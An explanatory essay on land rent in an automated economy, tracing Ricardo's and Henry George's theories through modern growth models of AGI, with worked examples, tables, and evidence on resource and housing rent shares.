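# Land rent in an automated economy: from Ricardo and Henry George to growth models of AGI

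## How Ricardo and Henry George explained rent

In economics, land means everything useful that nature supplies and people cannot produce, such as farmland, building sites, minerals and sunlight. Rent is the income its owners receive for its use. Economists traditionally treat land as one of three inputs, or factors of production. The other two are labour, which is the work people do, and capital, which is the tools, buildings and machines people have made. The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), described how a country's produce divides among the owners of these factors as rent, wages and profit, and observed that the proportions change as the country develops.

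Who gains from growth depends a good deal on which of these factors people can make more of. Capital is a reproducible factor. When a machine earns a high return, somebody builds another, and competition between the two lowers the return. Land is a fixed factor, so when a field or a city-centre site earns a high return, nobody can build a second one and its price rises instead. Labour is in between, since populations grow slowly.

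Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Some economists now ask what happens if AGI and robots turn labour into something that factories can make. Land might then be the main thing still scarce. These economists draw on Ricardo's reasoning. By 1879, the American writer Henry George had already extended that reasoning to complete automation.

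### Three grades of land

Ricardo defined rent narrowly, as payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". When a farmer leases a drained field with good barns, only part of the payment is rent in this sense. The rest is a return on the capital invested in the drains and barns. The definition also excluded payment for a coal mine, because the tenant removes the coal, but economists today usually count income from minerals as rent.

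Ricardo explained the size of rent with an example. Equal amounts of labour and capital yield 100 quarters of corn (a quarter was eight bushels) on the best land, 90 on the second grade and 80 on the third. In a new country with plenty of the best land, rent is zero, since anyone can take up a similar plot for nothing. Then population grows, the best land runs out and farmers start on the second grade. A farmer now does equally well using second-grade land rent-free or paying ten quarters a year for the best land, so competition among farmers raises the rent on the best land to ten quarters. Once the third grade comes into use, rent is ten quarters on the second grade and twenty on the best.

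The same thing happens within a single field. If the first £1,000 of capital yields 100 quarters and a second £1,000 yields only 85, the landlord can charge the difference of fifteen quarters as rent. Rent would therefore appear even if all land were equally good, as long as each addition of capital yielded less than the one before.

McDonald (2018), in *Mr. Ricardo's Theory of Land Rent*, added money prices to the example by supposing that each plot takes £1,000 of labour and capital. The corn grown on the worst plot in use then has to sell for at least £1,000.

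| Worst land in use | Price of a quarter | Rent on first grade | Rent on second grade | Rent on third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | £10.00 | 0 | not in use | not in use |
| Second grade | £11.11 | 10 quarters | 0 | not in use |
| Third grade | £12.50 | 20 quarters | 10 quarters | 0 |

All corn sells at one price, which must repay the farmer on the worst land, who pays no rent. Rent therefore cannot be what makes corn expensive. Ricardo wrote that "a rent is paid because corn is high". If landlords gave up all their rent, bread would cost the same, and the farmers who had paid rent would be richer.

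The same reasoning applies outside farming. Ricardo pointed out that manufacturers use air, water and the pressure of steam for free only because these are unlimited. If they varied in quality, existed in moderate amounts and had owners, those owners would collect rent too.

### Falling profits, and the trouble with machines

Ricardo drew a gloomy forecast from this. He thought wages stay close to the cost of supporting a worker and family, because population grows when wages are above that level and shrinks when they are below it. When corn becomes more expensive, money wages therefore have to rise, which reduces profit. In McDonald's version of the accounts, ten workers farm each plot, and each buys three quarters of corn a year and spends £30 on other things. With corn at £10, each worker's wage is £60, which leaves £400 of the £1,000 as profit. With corn at £12.50, the wage is £67.50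 and the profit is £325, while the owner of the best plot, who previously received nothing, collects £250.

Ricardo carried a similar calculation to its end, using figures that he admitted to choosing at random. Corn starts at £4 and climbs to £20. At that price, the 180 quarters from the best land divide into 144 for the landlord, 36 for the labourers and none for the farmer. He did not expect any economy to reach that point, because investors would stop adding capital well before profit fell to zero, once it no longer repaid their trouble and risk. Ricardo thought profits naturally tend to fall, though better machinery and farming science interrupt the decline from time to time. British farm rents later fell as a share of income, rather than rising as he expected.

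In Ricardo's account, scarce land reduces profits because it makes food more expensive, and employers have to pay workers enough to buy it. Machines do not need food, but they do need power and metal, so a version of the argument still holds if those run short.

Ricardo had a separate worry about machines, which he set out in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition in 1821. He had believed that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would find others, because the capital that had employed them still existed. He now thought this was wrong, and gave an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and implements and £13,000 pays wages. He makes a profit of £2,000 a year. One year, half his men build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. The capitalist is as rich as before, but after he takes his £2,000 profit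 out of the food and necessaries, only £5,500 is left to employ workers the next year. The gross produce has fallen from £15,000 to £7,500, but the capitalist's net income is still £2,000, so he has no reason to object.

Ricardo qualified this conclusion. He argued that inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how new savings are invested, rather than pulling capital out of existing jobs. Cheaper goods also make saving easier, and in time the new savings may employ everyone again. A country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, which would be worse for its workers, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Full automation would remove this last reassurance, because machinery could then run without workers.

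Ricardo's change of mind about machinery appalled the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, reconstructs his reply. McCulloch argued that nobody installs a machine unless it makes goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend, which creates work in the same trade or another. He thought total output could not fall without prices rising. Later critics such as Knut Wicksell also held that a competitive market would not let output shrink. Paul Samuelson, defending Ricardo in the 1980s, answered that these critics had misread Ricardo, whose result is compatible with an efficient market. Samuelson's reading seems better for the present purpose, because an economy can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and still have very low wages.

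Ricardo took the idea further in a letter to McCulloch of 30 June 1821, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. If machines could do all the work, he wrote, there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist". In this version, everything goes to the people who own or can hire the machines, and landlords play no part.

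### George's landowners

Henry George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), kept Ricardo's account of rent but concluded that landowners receive all the gains from economic progress. To reach that conclusion, he had to overturn Ricardo's result that better farming lowers rent. In Ricardo's example, four equal portions of capital on a farm yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain, for a total of 340 quarters and a rent of 60. A better manure then adds 25 quarters to each portion's yield. Three portions now yield 345 quarters, enough for the same population, so the farmer withdraws the fourth and rent falls to 30. Ricardo thought rent would recover only as population grew.

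The result does not always hold, even under its own assumptions. McDonald describes a counterexample by Alfred Marshall in which yields of 115, 65 and 60 rise by a third and the rent in corn goes up from 60 quarters to about 67, although the fall in the price of corn still leaves the landlord with less money. George's objection was instead that people never stop wanting more, whereas Ricardo's farmer withdraws capital because people want only 340 quarters. His evidence was a rich man in his own city who had once boiled his own beans and now kept a town house the size of a hotel, country estates and a racing stud, and so needed at least a thousand times as much land as before. This is thin evidence, because a rich person with other tastes would have made a different example.

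If wants have no limit, any saving of labour, whether from a sewing machine or a steam plough, goes into producing more wealth, which requires more land. *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter in Book IV of *Progress and Poverty*, works through this effect in a country whose population cannot grow. The worst land in use, which pays no rent, yields 20. Inventions then cut the labour and capital needed for any given product by a tenth. Land that would have yielded 18 now yields 20 for the same effort, so cultivation spreads to it. Workers and capitalists get what they got before, and the extra output goes to landowners as rent.

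George saw that his main example was only one of several possible cases. If there is enough land of quality 19 to absorb everyone the inventions displace, cultivation stops there, and wages and interest rise along with rent. If there is too little land even at 18, cultivation extends to worse land and wages fall. The outcome therefore depends on how much middling land is available, and George's claim that landowners take the entire gain holds only if the amounts of land are like those in his main example.

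George added two more causes of rising rent. People who settle close together can trade and specialise, so a growing population raises what labour produces on a central site, and the owner can charge for the location. And when owners expect land to rise in value, some hold it idle. This speculation pushes other people onto worse land sooner than necessary, which raises rent on all the better land. George thought good government would also raise land values. If the corrupt American cities became models of thrift, land there would simply cost more.

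### The end of labour

George then considered what would happen if labour-saving inventions reached perfection and producing wealth required no labour at all. He concluded, "Wages would be nothing, and interest would be nothing, while rent would take everything." Anyone who owned no land would live at the landowners' mercy, kept for their amusement or as paupers.

In George's theory, a worker can demand only what the same work would produce on rent-free land. If cultivation needs no labour, any land that yields something is worth using, so the only rent-free land yields nothing and the wage is also nothing. The argument is consistent, but it assumes that machines are free to run. If an hour of a machine's work uses up a pound's worth of energy and materials, a person who can do the same work can still earn up to a pound for it. That is more than nothing, though it may be too little to live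 on, especially where rising rents have made food expensive. People whom the landowners keep for amusement also, on a plain reading, earn a wage for a service.

The claim about interest is much weaker. George wrote that there would be no use for capital, yet the machines that replaced the workers are capital. A more charitable reading is that machines would cost only the natural materials in them, and competition would push the charge for using them down to that cost, which is all rent. But machines take time to build. Somebody has to pay for ore today and wait for the product, and few people will do that without a return. Ricardo had already argued that people stop accumulating once the return no longer repays the trouble and risk, which is why interest stays above zero. While machines are still few, their owners also earn a quasi-rent, a temporary scarcity income from something that people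 can produce only slowly. During that period, Ricardo's letter describes the economy better than George's chapter does. George also set aside the profits of patents and other monopolies, as not belonging to the general division of income, but a firm with exclusive rights to the perfect machine could keep much of what he assigned to land.

Rent is what remains after wages and interest, so it takes all of output only to the extent that those two incomes vanish. Land must also be scarce. If people had all they wanted while good land still lay unused, rent would be zero, as in Ricardo's new country, however capable the machines were. George rules this out by assuming that human wants are insatiable.

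### Is land just another kind of capital?

George wanted governments to shift all taxes onto rent, and the campaign for this "single tax" led economists to examine the theory behind it. The American economist John Bates Clark gave the most searching reply. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), he credited George's claim about wages on rent-free land with starting him on his own theory, but he opposed the single tax. *Economic essays*, a volume in Clark's honour, preserves a passage in which he called taking all land values by taxation "the quintessence of robbery".

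Clark objected that rent is not a distinct kind of income. In *Distribution as Determined by a Law of Rent* (1891), he imagined an isolated community with a billion dollars of capital, which workers join until there are a million of them. Each new worker adds less to output than the one before. The amount the last worker adds sets the wage for all, and whatever the earlier workers add above that wage goes to the owners of capital as interest. This surplus has exactly the same form as Ricardo's rent. If the number of workers is instead held constant while capital is added bit by bit, wages become the surplus. Clark considered land one of the forms in which a society invests its general fund of capital, alongside ships and looms.

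The arithmetic is right, and economists still use it, but it holds the quantities of labour and capital constant. Clark said he was describing a "static" society and left growth for later work. He also granted that land "is not produced, and has no normal cost". By contrast, when a house pays ten per cent on its cost, people build more houses until the return falls to the ordinary rate. Clark answered that this only moves capital from one use to another and does not determine what capital as a whole earns, which is true as long as the total stock of capital cannot grow. Over decades, saving adds machines, and each addition lowers what a machine earns, but saving cannot add land.

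Mason Gaffney, a later economist in George's tradition, rejected the idea of a common fund altogether. In *Land as a Distinct Factor of Production* (2004), he argued that land is not interchangeable with capital. Clark's own examples show why. An owner can let a ship wear out and put the money into looms, which leaves society with fewer ships and more looms. If an owner sells a field to buy a loom, the field only passes to someone else, and society has as much land as before.

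The distinction between fixed and reproducible factors, however, is less sharp than George's argument requires. People drain marshes and find new ore, and they use capital to get more out of the land they have, as Ricardo's farmer did with his second £1,000. A taller building can partly replace a second site. The share of an automated economy's income that would go to rent depends on how far machines can substitute for land in this way, which George's thought experiment cannot determine.

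## What growth models predict when machines replace labour but land is fixed

Growth models turn George's thought experiment into equations, which show how much of his conclusion depends on each assumption. They start from a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output for any combination of inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) writes output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour, meaning work by AI and robots that substitutes directly for human work. Because the formula adds H and M together, an hour of either adds the same amount to output. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

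As in Clark's theory, a worker earns what one more unit of labour would add to output. Suppose 100 people produce £1 million a year with a given stock of equipment, and labour and capital each receive half, so each worker earns £5,000. If one machine worker is added and nothing else changes, a standard version of the function implies that output rises by about £5,000, and about that much goes to the machine's owner. But labour is now slightly less scarce, so each person's wage falls by about £25. The 100 workers together lose about £2,500, which goes to the owners of the existing equipment.

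The two amounts match because of constant returns. If every input earns what its last unit adds to output, the payments add up to total output, so (H + M)F_L + K·F_K = Y, where F_L is the wage and F_K the return on capital. The newcomer adds F_L to output and takes F_L in pay, which leaves the total for everyone else unchanged. Any loss to existing labour is therefore a gain to capital. This gives (H + M)F_LL + K·F_KL = 0, where the first term is the fall in the wage bill and the second is the rise in capital's income. The same result holds if the other input is land or a skill that machines lack.

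Over a longer period, people also build more equipment. If machines and equipment are both cheap enough to reproduce, investors expand them in proportion, and the wage can return to where it was. Output is then proportional to the total stock of machines and equipment, and the economy can grow indefinitely through reinvestment, even without new inventions. Human labour's share of income falls towards zero because people do an ever smaller part of the work, but their pay need not fall. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this outcome "would not be too bad for workers", as long as workers care about their absolute income rather than their relative income. During the transition, however, wages drop for a time if equipment lags behind the supply of machines.

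### The return of scarcity

This changes once production needs land. In their conference slides from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) wrote the function as Y = F(H + M, K, land). Doubling the machines and equipment no longer doubles output, because the amount of land is fixed. Each round of investment adds less than the one before, and both real wages and the return on capital fall. They called this the "Return of Scarcity", in which fixed factors eventually limit growth and the owners of those factors "absorb all the rents". They specified that the limit applies to growth through accumulation, which leaves room for growth through better technology.

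Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explained the same result by imagining a second Earth. Copying the whole planet, including its land, would double world output, but doubling only the workers and tools would increase output by less than that. Barnett also pointed out that the floor under wages would no longer be the cost of keeping workers alive, as it was in Ricardo's account, but the cost of running the AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guessed that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. This forecast covers only wages, and people could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

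Workers can lose as consumers too. Even if everything used in production is reproducible, so that wages hold steady, land for housing is still fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz expected rich owners to outbid workers for sites near city centres, so that workers would move to the edge of the city and commute for longer. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) considered it possible that housing, energy and food would become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour.

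Some inputs are scarce today but not fixed in the long run. An advanced Nvidia AI chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, partly because few factories could make it. Korinek expected the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years, so part of that price is a quasi-rent, a return that lasts only until supply catches up. The scarcity of land, energy and raw materials is more lasting, although people may get better at extracting these resources and at turning one into another.

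### Where accumulation stops

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out how far investment would go. They divided human work into small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do those below an advancing frontier. They then added a fixed factor, M, for minerals or matter, so from here on M no longer means machines. Capital, K, now includes robots and computers, and L is human labour.

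Once automation has gone far enough that one more machine is as useful as one more person, output is

Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology. In a function of this type, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, each exponent is also a share of income. The exponent 1−α is therefore the rent share, the fraction of total income paid to owners of fixed factors.

The wage w and the return on capital R are both equal to what one more unit of K + L adds:

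w = R = αA(K + L)^(α−1) M^(1−α)

Since α is less than one, the exponent α−1 is negative, so more capital lowers both the wage and the return on capital, R. Investors keep adding capital only while R exceeds ρ + δ, where ρ is the yearly return savers want for waiting and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. When R has fallen to ρ + δ, investment only replaces what wears out, and the economy is in its steady state. The wage is then also ρ + δ, because a worker adds as much to output as a machine does.

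Korinek and Suh set ρ at 0.04 and δ at 0.10, so the steady-state wage, ρ + δ, is 0.14 units of output. Their figures imply that the wage starts at about 1.4 in the simulations without a fixed factor. Full automation, in which machines can do every task, cuts that wage to 0.5, and output then grows by 18% a year. With a fixed factor, the wage ends at 0.14 even if the rent share is very small, because ρ + δ does not depend on that share. With a very small share, though, the wage may take far longer to reach that level.

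The fixed factor also hurts workers when some tasks always remain beyond machines. In this model, human labour stops being scarce when the automated fraction of tasks exceeds capital's fraction of K + L. With nine units of capital for each unit of labour, for example, that happens when automation passes 90%. If there is no fixed factor, capital can grow fast enough to keep its fraction above the automated fraction, and wages can rise forever. A fixed factor stops capital from growing beyond its steady-state level, K*, so the automated fraction eventually exceeds capital's fraction as automation continues towards 100%.

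Korinek and Suh simulated this with a 10% share for M, in an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year and so never automates them all. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the same scenario without M, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. Because K* + L is proportional to M in the formula, an economy with ten times the minerals per worker would accumulate about ten times as much capital before accumulation stopped, and labour would stay scarce for longer.

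### Taking the surplus and taking all income

In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of minerals, a fixed factor, receive 10% of output both before and after automation. After automation, nearly all the rest goes to the owners of machines. Human labour gets αL/(K* + L), which is tiny if machines vastly outnumber people. The statement that owners of fixed factors absorb all the rents therefore does not imply George's claim that "rent would take everything".

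Mineral owners take the whole surplus above capital's required return. Suppose better technology eventually makes the economy ten times as large, and then stops improving. Each ton of minerals now earns ten times as much, while each machine and each hour of human work earns what it did before. Machine owners as a group earn more only because people saved to build ten times as many machines.

Much of capital's income in this model goes to replacing worn-out machines. If capital gets about 90% of output and ρ and δ are as above, replacement takes roughly 64% of output and leaves 26% for the machines' owners. The mineral owners' 10% of output is then about 28% of the 36% that people can spend.

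The rent share, 1−α, strongly affects how soon the fixed supply of land matters. When machines far outnumber people, the return on capital is proportional to K^−(1−α), so capital has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/(1−α)) before its return halves. Output grows by half that factor over the same period.

| Rent share | Growth in capital before its return halves | Growth in output by then |
|---|---|---|
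| 30% | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 10% | 1,024-fold | 512-fold |
| 5% | about 1,000,000-fold | about 500,000-fold |

In an economy with a 30% rent share, the scarcity of land would become noticeable after three or four doublings of capital. With a 5% share it would take twenty doublings, and by then the economy would have changed so much that the formula might no longer describe it.

### When technology keeps improving

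All of this holds A constant. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, let technology improve at a steady rate, g_A. Output then grows at the rate g_A plus α times the growth rate of capital. If people save a constant fraction of their income, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run, g_Y. So g_Y = g_A + α·g_Y, which rearranges to

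g_Y = g_A/(1−α)

If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 3.3% a year when land rent is 30% of income, by 10% when it is 10%, and by 20% when it is 5%. Fixed land therefore need not stop growth, but it does prevent the growth rate itself from continually rising. Trammell and Korinek compare this case with an economy in which human labour is the bottleneck and capital receives 33% of income. If automation raises capital's share to 95% and leaves 5% to land, long-run growth becomes more than ten times faster.

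Wages do not keep rising with output. If technology improves people and machines equally, the wage still equals the return on capital, which savers' preferences hold constant. That return is higher than in an economy that has stopped growing, because people who expect to be richer later want a higher return for postponing consumption. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage would be 0.34 if the economy grew 10% a year, rather than 0.14 if it had stopped growing, and it would stay at that level while output doubled every seven years.

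This result depends on people and machines being perfect substitutes. Trammell and Korinek also considered the case where they are very good but imperfect substitutes and all new technology improves machines. Their condition for rising wages is then that the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is below 1/(1−α). This threshold is 20 when the rent share is 5%, which is very high, so even a slight preference for human work in some uses could be enough to raise wages. Korinek listed childcare, sport and religious services as work where customers may insist on a person. Labour's share of income could still fall towards zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that every standard model of automation and growth implies this if automation goes far enough. Wages can still rise in that case if total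 income grows faster than labour's share shrinks.

Barnett doubted that technology could offset scarcity forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument is persuasive about the very long run, but it doesn't settle what will happen over the next few centuries, and Barnett expected innovation to offset scarcity for many years after AGI arrives.

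### How easily machines can stand in for land

The Cobb-Douglas function keeps the rent share constant because it sets the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, σ, at 1. An input that becomes relatively scarce gains a larger share of income if σ is below 1 and loses share if σ is above 1. When other inputs grow by a factor x and land stays the same, the ratio of land's income to all other income is multiplied by x^((1−σ)/σ).

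In an economy where rent is 5% of income, the ratio of rent to other income is 5 to 95. If other inputs grow tenfold and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio becomes 50 to 95 and the rent share rises to 34%. If σ = 2, the exponent is −0.5 and the share falls to 1.6%.

| σ | Rent share at the start | After 10-fold growth in other inputs | After 100-fold | After 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
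| 0.5 | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The million-fold figure also depends on σ. With the same 5% starting share and σ = 0.5, the return on capital halves after capital grows only about ninefold, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines people build.

George's conclusion therefore holds as a limiting case. Trammell and Korinek note that, with σ below 1, the fixed factor's share rises towards one as the effective quantity of machinery grows. This requires machinery to keep growing, but as Ricardo saw, people stop investing when it no longer pays. If σ is 0.5, the return on capital starts at 0.5, and investors stop when it falls to 0.14, as in Korinek and Suh's figures, then other inputs grow about 19-fold and the rent share stops at about half. Better machines would restart investment and push the rent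 share higher.

When σ is below 1 and machines are abundant, however, land limits production, so more or better machines add very little to output. The improvements that still help are land-augmenting ones, which get more out of each acre or ton, such as higher-yield crops or Korinek's example of skyscrapers. If these raise the effective amount of land by 2% a year, the economy can grow by at most 2% a year in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz expected inventors to focus on such improvements, because saving land becomes more profitable as land's share of costs rises. They concluded that all technological progress would eventually be land-augmenting.

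The more optimistic formula, g_A/(1−α), implies the same requirement less visibly. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a 5% rent share, a 1% improvement in general technology has the same effect as about 20% more land. Growth of 20% a year therefore means getting about a fifth more output from each acre every year. Trammell and Korinek chose σ = 1 partly because natural resources receive less than 5% of income today and that share is not appreciably rising. σ = 1 is a reasonable middle case for moderate growth, but today's share is weak evidence about an economy a thousand times larger, where the easy ways of saving land might already be in use.

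### Limits on energy and computing

Some recent work treats energy or computing, instead of land, as the limit on growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates the world's energy resources with demand growing by 2% a year without AI, which doubles it in about 35 years, and by 15% a year with AI, which doubles it in less than five. Slower growth postpones depletion but doesn't change the shape of the curves. The simulation assumes both growth rates and holds them constant. It leaves out an effect included in the growth models, where scarcity lowers the return on new machines and so slows investment.

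*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) matters more to the argument because, in its model, a physical limit can keep people in work. The title refers to roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find easy, such as walking on rough ground, take machines a great deal of computation. The model builds on economist Pascual Restrepo's idea of bottleneck tasks. Output can grow without limit only if the amount of such a task performed, or the value of an additional unit of it, also grows without limit. If total computing power can grow forever, human labour is sure to persist only if automating some essential physical task would take infinite computing power, which is hard to believe of any real task. If computing power has a ceiling, a task that takes a large but finite amount can be enough.

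Korinek and Suh's fixed factor has the opposite effect on workers, mainly because they assumed that a unit of capital does every automated task equally well. If some tasks use far more computing than others, a society with limited computing would use it where it achieves most and leave the other tasks to people. A ceiling on computing also does not guarantee rent for the owners of computers. Song (2026) showed in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that the rent on a fixed stock can vanish as each computer becomes more productive.

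A job kept in this way may not pay enough to live on. The cost of running a machine still caps the wage, though the cap could be high if the task needs a lot of computing and energy is expensive. Barnett warned that wages could be too low to buy food even under comparative advantage, the principle that people can always gain by specialising in what they give up least to do. Korinek made the same point about horses, which still have a comparative advantage over engines in some work but lost most of their economic value when engines arrived.

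## Whether rents are rising and how near the physical limits are

How soon fixed land would slow an automated economy depends on how large rent's share of income is today and whether it is already growing. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. That share was much higher in the distant past, and the essay found few signs that it is rising again.

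### Farmland, minerals and city land

The 5% figure comes from Eden and Kuruc (2024), *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, which studies whether a larger population makes people poorer by spreading natural resources more thinly. For oil, gas, coal, minerals and timber, they used World Bank estimates of rents as a percentage of GDP. For farmland, they multiplied the value of farm output by the US Department of Agriculture's estimates of land's share of farming costs, about 20–30%. Together, these rents have stayed below 5% of world income since 1970, with no trend, and their main calculation uses 3%.

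The figure is low partly because little of the world's income now comes from farming. If farming is 4% of an economy and land accounts for a quarter of farming costs, farmland earns 1% of national income. In societies that lived mainly by farming, land's share was above 20%. As people became richer, they spent most of the extra money on things that need little farmland, whereas George had expected growing wants to require ever more land.

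The lack of a trend is also evidence about the elasticity of substitution, σ. The world's population doubled over the period, and labour and capital both grew faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If σ were well below 1, resources should have gained income share, so Eden and Kuruc inferred that σ is close to 1. This inference assumes that technology improved all inputs equally. Eden and Kuruc also cite work by John Hassler and colleagues, who showed that resources can be hard to replace in the short run and still keep a constant share, provided inventors keep finding ways to use less of them. On that reading, fifty years of resource-saving inventions have kept the share flat, and it could rise if those inventions stopped.

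Eden and Kuruc left out urban land. They argued that its value comes from the buildings and people nearby, and that humanity could make more of it by building more cities. Trammell acknowledges in a footnote that the share is much higher with urban land included.

Evidence on housing suggests a different trend. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) studied the share of income, after depreciation, that goes to owners of capital in the G7, a group of large rich economies. Housing contributed about 3 percentage points of this share in 1950 and nearly 10 by 2010. The rest of the economy's contribution fell until the 1970s and then only partly recovered, so housing accounts for the whole long-run increase.

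Much of this housing income is rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which statisticians have to estimate. Rognlie noted that some of it is a reward for the owners' own work on their homes, so the estimated level may be too high. But home ownership did not spread nearly enough to explain a threefold increase. Rognlie attributed the increase to scarcer land and more expensive building, while people cut back on housing by less than its price rose. Their spending on housing therefore went up, as expected if σ is below 1.

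Housing income includes a return on buildings as well as on land. Knoll, Schularick and Steger, in *No Price Like Home* (2017), separated the two using house prices from 14 advanced economies since 1870. They assumed that land makes up half the value of a house and calculated land prices from house prices and construction costs. Between 1950 and 2012, after inflation, average house prices rose 3.3-fold, construction costs 1.5-fold and land prices 7.5-fold. Land accounts for 84% of the rise in house prices. That figure ranges from 76% to 92% if land's assumed share of a house's value ranges from a quarter to three quarters.

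The earlier record fits Ricardo and George less well. Residential land prices stayed roughly constant before the First World War, while populations and incomes grew, and then fell between the wars. They did not return to their 1913 level until the 1970s. Railways and cars may partly explain this, because they brought more land within reach of city centres.

Adding Rognlie's 10% to Eden and Kuruc's 5% would be a mistake, because Rognlie's figure includes buildings and is a share of private income after depreciation. Which definition to use depends on the question. Eden and Kuruc had good reason to omit urban land when asking whether nature limits growth, since high rents in central London do not mean that the world is running out of ground. But the omission is serious when the question is who receives the income, because the owner of a central site collects rent whether its value comes from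 nature or from the neighbours.

Automation could also change which land is valuable. Trammell pointed out that the $411,000 price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value therefore comes from the building or from being near other people, and the essay predicts that both will matter less when machines do the work. A robot factory can stand in a desert if it has power. Urban rents might then fall while sunny or mineral-rich land becomes more expensive, although people with more free time may still compete to live near one another.

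### Why land prices are weak evidence about rents

Knoll and colleagues measured what people pay to own land, which can change without any change in what tenants pay to use it. If rent grows at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, then

price = rent/(r − g)

This follows from Rognlie's formula for the yearly cost of using a piece of capital, with depreciation set to zero because land does not wear out. The table applies it to a site that earns a rent of 10 a year.

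| Required return, r | Growth of rent, g | Price of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 333 |
| 4% | 2% | 500 |
| 5% | 3% | 500 |
| 20% | 10% | 100 |

A one-point fall in the required return raises the price by half, although the tenant still pays 10. Part of the 7.5-fold rise in land prices could have come from a fall in required returns, so Rognlie's figures, which measure income, are better evidence about rents.

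The last row could describe an economy after AGI. Rents grow five times as fast as in the first row, yet the site costs 70% less because investors can earn such high returns on machines. At these rates, the site would take about 16 years to become more expensive than the one in the first row. Neither falling land prices after AGI nor rising prices today would therefore show whether George's theory is right.

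Doucet (2026) reports in *Does Georgism Work?* that newly rich AI workers and investors are bidding up land prices in San Francisco and Seoul. Prices could be rising because rents have risen, because buyers expect them to rise, or because wealthy buyers will accept a lower return on a home they want to live in. Even if rents have risen, two cities are weak evidence about land's share of world income, since people who move to San Francisco reduce demand somewhere else. The San Francisco boom also depends on highly paid people wanting to live near their work, and full automation would remove that reason to live there. Better evidence would be a rise in what tenants pay as a share of income, across whole countries.

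### When cheaper goods raise the rent on land

Song examined a way for rents to rise even if production needs no land at all. In this model, people start with a fixed total, M, of a basic resource that also serves as money. They can consume it directly or turn it into automated goods, and they also bid for a fixed good such as land. If q is the price of automated goods, X the quantity people buy, p the price of using the fixed good and S its supply, then

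pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

The left side is total rent. On the right, qX is total spending on automated goods, and β and γ measure how much people value the fixed good and the basic resource. Automation therefore raises rent only if it reduces total spending on automated goods, and that spending does not necessarily fall when the goods become cheaper.

Suppose M is 100 and people value the fixed good and the basic resource equally. If they spend 40 on automated goods, rent is 60. If those goods become cheaper and people spend only 20 on them, rent rises to 80. But if people buy so much more at the lower prices that spending reaches 60, rent falls to 40.

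The outcome depends on how quickly people tire of additional automated goods. Song simulated the economy with different values of a parameter that measures this. At 0.6, where people tire slowly, automation lowered the price of the fixed good by 3.7 units. At 1 the price did not change, and at 1.8 it rose by 7.1 units. These results come from the model's equations, not from empirical data.

The identity also requires the strong assumptions that everyone gives the fixed good the same weight relative to the basic resource, that markets are competitive, and that there is only one fixed good. Automated production uses none of the fixed good, so the model leaves out the scarcity Korinek and Stiglitz studied, in which factories run short of land.

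Whether rent rises also depends on the units used to measure it. Song measures rent in a basic resource whose total automation cannot increase. In the example where rent falls from 60 to 40, suppose automated goods now cost a tenth as much as before. Landowners can then buy nearly seven times as many of those goods with 40 as they could with 60. Song's equations imply that rent measured in automated goods always rises as people acquire more of them, because people will give up more of a plentiful good to get a scarce one. The spending condition determines only whether landowners gain relative to owners of the basic resource.

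### How much room is left

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether land or energy would run short soon enough to keep world output from growing more than 30% a year. Their main model lets the economy invest in research as well as machines, unlike the models with a fixed rate of technological progress. They used earlier estimates of how hard new ideas are to find to calculate that growth accelerates if the returns to scale on everything people can accumulate exceed 0.68.

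Returns of 0.68 mean that doubling all machines and equipment raises output about 1.6-fold. Doubling research effort eventually raises productivity about 1.25-fold, and 1.6 times 1.25 is 2, so at the threshold, doubling investment in both only doubles output. Above the threshold, output more than doubles, which allows still more investment, and growth speeds up.

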